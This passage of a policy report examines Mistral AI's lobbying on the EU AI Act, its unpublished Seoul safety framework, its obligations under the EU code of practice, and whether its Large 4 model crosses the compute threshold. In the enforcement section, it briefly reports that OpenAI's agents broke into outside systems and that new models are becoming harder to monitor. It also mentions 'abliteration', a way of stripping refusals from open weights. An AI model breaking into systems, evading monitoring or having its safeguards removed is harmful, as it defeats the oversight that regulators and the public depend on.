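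O's position also raises a conflict-of-interest question. He left the government in May 2022. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and the group cites reports that his stake earned him €23 million. He and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the prime minister on generative AI. These facts explain the senators' unease, but they are not evidence that O changed the government's position.

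Critics also accuse him of changing his own position. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." In 2026 he told the inquiry that his positions had not moved "one iota" and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text in September 2023. But months before that date, signatories of an open letter he helped to start had already asked for changes to the Act. His account makes more sense if he meant the computation threshold, which negotiators took up that autumn. His 2022 remark was also general and predated ChatGPT.

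### The December compromise and open models

The Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to meet transparency rules, and developers of models above the computation threshold would have heavier duties. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the deal had removed most of the binding obligations the Parliament wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold.

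The AI Act partly exempts developers of open models unless a model poses systemic risk, according to France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). The exemption helps a company that publishes small and medium-sized models, as Mistral then did, until its models become powerful enough to reach that level. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, since a developer cannot recall weights it has published. The exemption was narrower than Mensch wanted. TIME reported in 2024 that he opposed limits on developers' freedom to share their models.

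Mistral lost the argument about principle, because the Act does regulate models, but it did much better on the practical terms. "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," Mensch told Le Monde. Mistral's lobbying may have helped, but the tiered approach was under discussion before the three governments intervened, so a threshold that spared smaller developers might have survived without the lobbying.

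### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models through its cloud service. Mistral had spent the previous year telling governments that strict rules would prevent Europe from having an AI industry independent of the United States, so the announcement embarrassed some of the people who had defended the company.

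The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. People involved in the Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, and some thought Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

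Part of the suspicion turned out to be right. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that they took place while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules. Officials who heard Mistral appeal to European independence would surely have wanted to know about the talks.

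The claim that Mistral was acting for Microsoft is much less certain. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and its founders had signed the open letter long before the deal. The final threshold also excluded Mistral's models but included GPT-4, the main product of OpenAI, Microsoft's closest AI partner. A lobbyist working mainly for Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted that, although Microsoft benefited from the general weakening of the text.

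Mistral does not appear to have answered the charge directly. Its broader defence is that it is too small to win a lobbying contest. Mensch told the 2026 inquiry that American companies have many more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral and are the ones who win when new rules are written.

### The request for a pause in July 2025

For a while Mensch seemed to have accepted the Act. In March 2025 he said that it might have been premature and too focused on the technology, but that it was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He was more worried about Europe's fragmented market.

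Four months later, Mensch signed a letter asking the EU to suspend much of the AI Act. The letter, published on 3 July 2025, called for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies, whose website lists 58 signatories, including "Arthur Mensch, Mistral". Press reports at the time counted fewer than 50, so some signatories must have joined later. Mensch was not one of them, since ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* named him a few days after publication. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve also signed, for the health insurer Alan. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) describes him as an early adviser to Mistral and one of its major shareholders.

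The pause proposed in the letter covered the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and explicitly included the obligations for general-purpose models, due on 2 August 2025. It would have delayed the only part of the Act that deals with dangerous capabilities in the models themselves, for every developer, including OpenAI and Google.

The signatories' complaint about timing was fair, because companies were a month away from new duties and the code of practice meant to explain how to meet them had not come out. The complaint became much weaker a week later, when the code was published. Mistral signed the code. The Commission refused the pause, and the duties on models began to apply in August as planned, with enforcement for new models to follow a year later, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025).

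Governments were asking for a delay before the companies did. Poland raised the idea at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports.

### Simplifying the rules in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package moves the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, bans some further uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The companies got a version of the pause they wanted for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models. Mistral's influence on that result is impossible to isolate because so many companies and governments wanted it. O, who now runs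 a company making AI products for children's education, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay because the high-risk rules protect children.

While the EU was considering the package, Mensch and six other chief executives, including those of Airbus, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML, met Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They also published an article asking for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", The Stack reported.

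In its policy playbook, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and its laws on data and cybersecurity, and to excuse companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one elsewhere. It wants a single platform for reporting incidents and another for compliance documents. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to be able to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Most of these changes would cut paperwork without obviously reducing safety, and a single incident platform might help regulators notice problems sooner.

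Mistral's request that new rules apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines exist could have larger effects. Companies would not have to guess what a vague duty means, but the request sets no final date, so a slow or deadlocked standards committee could delay a safety rule indefinitely. This risk is greatest for rules about new dangers, because agreed testing methods take longest to develop for them. In the playbook, Mistral also asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models, but does not specify where it would set them. The higher the threshold, the fewer developers would face the heaviest duties.

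Mistral favours new obligations in some areas. Its playbook proposes that AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue be required to publish independently checked assessments of their environmental impact before they can bid for public contracts. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, so the rule would soon cover it too, though it had already commissioned such an assessment of its models. The playbook also proposes that training above "a defined compute threshold" be done only on certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. Mistral objects to rules that depend on a model's training regardless of its eventual use, but it evidently makes exceptions when a rule would favour European suppliers.

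## The Seoul commitments and the missing safety framework

In 2023, opponents of binding rules for AI models often proposed voluntary commitments instead. Mistral and fifteen other companies agreed to one set of these, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that deadline, Mistral had not published one.

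### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has eight numbered paragraphs and deals with "severe risks" without defining the term. Most of the paragraphs describe a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build and release.

The first step is risk assessment, which the companies promised to carry out throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Assessment before release matters most for a developer of open weights, because it cannot withdraw a model afterwards.

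Each company then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and checks whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, which for Mistral is the French government. But each company makes the final choice, and the thresholds differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk's company xAI sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

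Next, the company explains which measures will keep the risk below its thresholds, such as training the model to behave differently or protecting unreleased weights from theft. It also describes in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no measure can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

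This is the strongest promise in the text, and it depends entirely on the thresholds. Because Mistral has never published any, outsiders can't tell whether any model it has released broke the promise.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies promised to keep improving their methods, to assign roles and enough resources, and to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share more with their governments. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their work. Separately, they affirmed existing good practices, such as internal and external red teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do.

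The text gives companies a good deal of freedom. Their methods "may evolve", provided they publicly explain any change. A company that had decided a framework was the wrong tool could have used this clause to say so.

### Who has published a framework

The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, included comments from all sixteen companies except Mistral, Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver. The lack of a comment is poor evidence of what Mistral intended, since Naver later published a framework.

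The first count after the deadline came on 19 February 2025 from the Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies. It found that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

Not having a published safety framework became less normal during 2025. The evaluator METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025 the list included twelve companies. Ten had signed the commitments in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later.

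| Status in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Another kind of document published | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework published | Inflection AI, **Mistral AI**, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, also recorded that Mistral had signed the commitments but not published a framework. Of the seven signatories the index covers, only Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published one. The index's grading sheets describe each company's framework point by point, but Mistral's column instead quotes the Seoul text, marked "just for reference". The reviewers gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks. The evidence is now six months old, and Mistral may have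 published a framework since.

The published frameworks are not very good, which limits how much the public loses when one is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found commitments so vague that readers could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

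Companies also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Critics could catch these retreats because the earlier pledges were public, whereas Mistral could change any internal limits it has without outsiders knowing. Mistral could still reasonably say that a framework proves little about how safe a company is.

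### Does Mistral make frontier models?

Mistral does not appear to have publicly explained why it missed the deadline. It also did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, which included questions about safety practices and frameworks. The defences below are therefore ones that Mistral could offer, but there is no sign that it has.

The commitments cover only "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Mensch wrote in June 2026 that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. If so, Mistral could argue in its defence that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to write a framework about.

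Read literally, though, that definition would excuse most of the sixteen companies, since only one or two have a model that matches the best at any given moment. The governments that announced the deal clearly didn't read it this way. The UK government wrote that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" if they had not already done so. The law firm Freshfields likewise described the framework and its thresholds as something each company had agreed to. Mistral was also not seen as a market leader when it signed, as Tech Monitor listed it among the "smaller AI players", along with Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute.

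Other companies that trail the leading AI developers have published frameworks, including Naver, Cohere and G42. METR has drafted an example for "pre-frontier" AI, which it offers as an illustration rather than a recommendation. A company in Mistral's position could write a few pages stating which dangerous abilities its models lack, how it tests for them and what it would do if a future model had them. This would take little work, and it would be useful even if the company never caught up with the leaders.

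The definition also leaves unclear whether "most advanced models" means those of May 2024 or the most advanced at any given time. On the first reading, Mistral's latest model, Large 4, almost certainly qualifies, because Mensch said in October 2026 that the company was only a few months behind the American leaders. On the second, Mistral may fall outside the definition until it catches up. Even then, it would need a framework before it reached the frontier, because a company has to set its limits before it trains and tests the model that might cross them.

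Critics might also point to Mistral's advertising. When Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it used the heading "Frontier performance" and wrote that the model "pushes the frontier of open-weight performance". When it released the weights later that month, it claimed to be "advancing the frontier of open models in agentic coding and cybersecurity".

These phrases are weaker evidence than they look. The frontier of open models means the best models anyone can download, which may be well behind the best models that exist. In the launch announcement, Mistral also treats "frontier" models as a separate group, which Large 4 surpasses in a few areas such as visual grounding, the ability to connect words to the right part of an image. Mistral was using the word for its prestige without quite claiming that Large 4 met the Seoul definition.

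The claim about open models still matters for safety, because the strongest downloadable model may carry a high marginal risk. The Seoul definition is flawed because it ignores marginal risk, and Mistral would be relying on that flaw if it used this defence. The argument better justifies not running the whole procedure on every small model Mistral makes.

### Could other documents do the same job?

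IBM's case suggests that METR would not be satisfied if Mistral instead said that its existing policies already cover the subject. METR does not count IBM's published summary of its AI governance practices as a framework because the summary is not a policy for managing severe risks. Terms of use would have a similar problem because they restrict what customers may do with a model, whereas a framework commits the developer to act when the model itself becomes too dangerous.

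Mistral has a better argument under the EU code of practice, which requires a framework much like the one it promised in Seoul. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treated the code's version as another name for the policies that AI companies already had. If Mistral has written one for the EU, it may have done most of the work it promised.

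This can't excuse the original delay, because Mistral signed the code about five months after the Paris deadline. The speaker explained that companies give these documents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, whereas the Seoul promise was to publish. A regulator can ask follow-up questions and see material that would be dangerous to publish, but researchers, customers and governments outside the EU cannot check an unpublished document.

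A company can meet both obligations with little extra effort. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has a public compliance framework that covers its duties under both the EU's AI Act and Californian law. Mistral could publish its EU framework without the sensitive parts, as the Seoul text allows. The defence fails altogether if Mistral has no such framework.

### Why missing the deadline carries no penalty

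The Seoul text describes its commitments as "voluntary". It is neither legislation nor a treaty, and it is not set up as a contract, since the companies received nothing specific in return and no other party gained a right to demand performance. It provides for no monitor, complaints procedure or penalties. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but gained no power to enforce them. The text therefore gives courts and regulators no rule to apply against Mistral for failing to publish a safety framework.

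Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul commitments, said in the press release that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some of those measures now exist. Laws in California and New York require large frontier developers to describe their danger thresholds in a framework. In the EU, following the Code of Practice is optional, but the duties it covers are legally binding (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

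The commitments are not legally binding, so they rely on reputation. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. This puts pressure on a company only if people who matter to it care whether it is doing enough. Mistral does not seem to have suffered much for missing the deadline. It has since raised billions of euros and continued to sell to governments. Its home government, which the Seoul text names as a source of advice on thresholds, still treats it as a partner on AI safety.

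On 9 November 2026, Mistral signed new promises at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Mistral agreed to this less than nine months after Mensch called extreme risks science fiction.

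Some of the new promises go further than the Seoul text. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that outsiders can compare them. Developers of frontier models acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique for removing refusals from a model whose weights are available. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded. Mistral's signature does not show whether it considers itself a frontier developer, because companies such as Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, also signed.

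The declaration is weaker in other respects. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks effective enforcement. The declaration also doesn't repeat the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce enough. It sets no deadline for companies to publish anything, so critics will find it harder to show that a signatory is late.

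## The EU code of practice: what Mistral signed and what it owes

Mistral faces no penalty if it breaks the promises it made in Seoul or Paris, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models that breach the AI Act. The code of practice that Mistral signed in July 2025 describes one way of meeting the Act's duties. The extent of Mistral's duties depends largely on whether any of its models poses systemic risk as the Act defines it, which the company does not seem to have disclosed.

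### The three chapters and their legal effect

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Under them, developers keep a written record of each model, give the relevant parts to firms that build on it, and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk, whom the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

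Signing the code is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the code creates no binding obligations of its own. Those come from the Act and apply to every developer it covers, whether or not the developer signs. If a signatory with a systemic-risk model never wrote a safety framework, the Commission could not fine it for breaking the code. But the company would lose its easiest way to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks, which the Act requires.

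The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must prove compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

*AI Act*, a commentary published by Mondaq, says signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance". But the code's opening section, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission's AI Office could still find a signatory in breach.

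The AI Office can already enforce the duties for new models, but it must wait until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025. Large 4 gets no grace period because Mistral launched it in October 2026.

### An early signature without a public explanation

Mistral agreed to sign the code almost immediately after the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. When OpenAI said the next day that it would sign, MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) called it the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral. A week earlier, Mensch had signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can dislike a law's timetable and still want the simplest way to comply with it.

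Neither Mistral's reasons for signing nor its comments on the drafts seem to be public. The practical advantages may be enough to explain the decision. Mistral also sells to governments and banks, which must satisfy their own regulators and prefer suppliers whose documents are in order.

Signing may have required little of Mistral, because the safety chapter imposes no duties on a company without a systemic-risk model. Several of the 21 companies on the Commission's list of full signatories are small firms that are unlikely to train such a model soon. The signature is therefore weak evidence of how seriously Mistral takes catastrophic risk, and its actions once it has a model above the threshold will be much better evidence.

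Mistral accepted all three chapters of the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On 18 July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's duties under the Act stayed the same. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. It evidently found the rules about dangerous capabilities easier to accept than those about documentation and training data.

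### The safety chapter as a procedure

The full text of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, has ten commitments that together describe what a company does from before a model's release until well after it. A developer might, for example, plan to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

The developer first writes a safety framework. Besides the risk tiers, safeguards and forecasts described earlier, the framework lists points during training at which the developer will run quick tests, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if something suggests the framework is inadequate or staff are not following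 it.

Next the developer identifies the risks. It must consider the four that the code specifies, which include cyber offence, and it also looks for others that its model might pose. It then writes scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that a criminal group downloads the model and uses it to break into hospital networks.

The developer then analyses each risk. The tests must be at least "state-of-the-art", and some must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for. It also estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It may give a numerical range, but it may also use a word such as "moderate", which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

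The developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Publishing the weights is one accepted way of giving access, so a company like Mistral, which already publishes weights, can meet part of this duty that way.

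The developer now decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has defined tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. It adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. As in Seoul, each company sets its own thresholds, but here a regulator reads the reasoning and can object to it.

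Of the code's requirements, those on safeguards are the hardest to reconcile with open weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its output or limit access to customers it has checked. But the safeguards must withstand attacks, including further training, and the developer must take account of how it plans to distribute the model. This is best read as requiring a company that plans to publish weights to show that the risk is acceptable even after users have removed the refusals. The code does not forbid open release, but it lists holding back the weights "initially" as one possible safeguard.

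The developer must also protect the weights from theft until it publishes them. This requirement does not apply if a more capable model is already available to download.

Before or at release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that officials can judge the results themselves. A developer acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later. Developers generally owe an update every six months for their most capable models.

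The company must make someone responsible for this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing the management of risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole arrangement is adequate. In the structure the code offers as a model, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This is meant to stop one person from both pushing for a launch and judging whether it is safe.

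Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements and write shorter reports. Mistral, with 1,000 employees, appears to be too big for these concessions, because the EU's usual limits are 250 employees for a small or medium-sized enterprise and 750 for a "small mid-cap".

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadlines depend on the harm.

| Harm that the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
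|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs, but one that has published the weights may never find out. The code partly makes up for this by having signatories follow police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report problems. These sources are much less complete than a log, and an attacker has no reason to mention which model they used.

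### What must be public

Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports, but they promise to publish summaries only "as necessary". Officials who receive the documents must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

The rules on ordinary documentation are similar. The AI Office can ask for a model's technical record, and firms that build on the model normally receive the information meant for them within 14 days. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing this documentation. They must publish contact details for requesting it, and the Act itself requires a public summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also publish their criteria for choosing outside evaluators, so that evaluators know how to apply.

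Mistral could therefore have written a detailed framework, tested Large 4 thoroughly and reported everything to EU regulators without the public seeing any of it. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, the lack of a public framework does not prove that Mistral broke the rules.

If Mistral has done good safety work but keeps it confidential, it gets no credit for it outside the AI Office and cannot expect critics to assume that the work exists. Some confidentiality is justified, since a full report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could help attackers, but Mistral could publish a summary that leaves out such details.

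### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Whether Mistral has to do any of the safety work depends on the Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* that the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or before training if it can reasonably foresee that the model will meet it.

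The Act's partial exemption for open models does not cover models above the systemic-risk threshold. For such a model, Mistral would have to provide the documentation and follow the full safety procedure, however permissive the licence.

A developer can challenge the presumption by submitting evidence that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. Mistral would have some support from the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. In a statement published with the code, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, because the law is aimed at risks specific to the most advanced models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or create a quick way to contest the presumption.

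Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers models that are increasingly far behind the leaders.

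Mistral would find it harder to contest the presumption for Large 4 than for an ordinary model of the same size, because it has advertised Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity, and cyber offence is one of the four risks the code singles out. Mistral could answer that other companies' models are better overall, or that defenders gain more than attackers do. The Commission would have to weigh those claims against Mistral's marketing.

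### Does Large 4 cross the line?

Mistral has published enough about Large 4 for a rough estimate of its training compute. The model has one trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens or the length of the training run, so both calculations below rest on assumptions.

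The first uses a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations per token

10^25 ÷ 294 billion ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Large 4 would therefore exceed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral may have used less. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. But the Act counts computation cumulatively, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which the rule leaves out. Modern developers use a lot of computation for both, so the true total is probably higher than the rule suggests.

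The second calculation starts from the hardware. It assumes that each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed Nvidia advertises for this generation in 16-bit arithmetic. It also assumes that training achieves 35% of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 operations per second

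10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 3 million seconds, or about 35 days

Different assumptions change the estimate, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the chips achieved only 20% of their peak speed, Mistral would need about 61 days, and at 50%, about 24. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips can do about twice as fast, could shorten the time further.

The hardware could thus have taken Large 4 over the threshold in one to two months. Mistral may, however, have used some of the chips for other work or for only part of that time. Still, Mistral calls Large 4 its largest and most capable model to date, and a company with the resources to keep training such a model would be unlikely to stop after a few weeks. Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but only Mistral's own figures could confirm it.

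Published estimates do not establish whether Large 4 is above the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 12 notable models above it by April 2026, but that count predates Large 4.

If Large 4 is above the threshold and the public preview of 6 October 2026 put it on the market, Mistral had to settle its framework by 22 September and send the AI Office its Model Report by 6 October, or by 27 October if the office accepted an interim version. Publishing the weights later that month changed how people could use the model and which safeguards they could remove, so Mistral would probably have had to assess that step as well. If Large 4 is below the threshold, Mistral had none of these obligations for the model, and its main duties concerned copyright and the public summary of training data.

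### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The largest possible fine, 3% of annual revenue, is fairly small for Mistral. If the company reaches its target of €1 billion in annual revenue, the fine would be at most €30 million, or 1% of what it raised from investors in September. An order to withdraw a model from its home market would probably hurt more. Even that would have limited effect on a model with open weights, since people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

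The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

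Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, so a company without a letter might be either cooperative or too small to matter. A letter to Mistral with the additional safety questions, however, would suggest that the AI Office regards it as the developer of a systemic-risk model.

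The Commission has directed its public criticism at American companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

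The closest thing to a known case involving Mistral came in October 2025, before the powers took effect. A Dutch privacy investigation into chatbots' election advice appeared to expose early violations of the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the three companies could face legal risk and that the Commission had received the findings. The case concerned damage to democratic processes, which can be a systemic risk but is not catastrophic in the sense used here.

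By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Mistral had notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model or published a summary of an EU safety framework, or that the Commission had taken action against it. Mistral may have notified the Commission privately, and the Commission may have questioned the company without announcing it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and an entry for Large 4 would confirm that Mistral must follow the full procedure.

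The lack of action is also weak evidence that Mistral complies, because the AI Office has few people to check. Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, so a Mistral employee or customer who saw a problem could report it.

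In November, CeSIA and two other non-profits, The Future Society and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computation a company has used. To verify this for Large 4, officials would need to know how many tokens Mistral trained on and how long its 3,800 chips ran. The Commission already has the power to request this information.

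## What Mistral publishes about safety

The European Commission can demand Mistral's test results and training records, but everyone else has to rely on what the company publishes. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that automatically archives companies' terms, recorded that Mistral's online Legal Center contained terms of service, contract terms for businesses, a usage policy, privacy and cookie policies and a licence notice. None of these is a safety framework. Elsewhere, Mistral publishes principles on child safety, tools for filtering what a model writes, and model cards, which are technical pages about individual models.

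### The usage policy and where it stops

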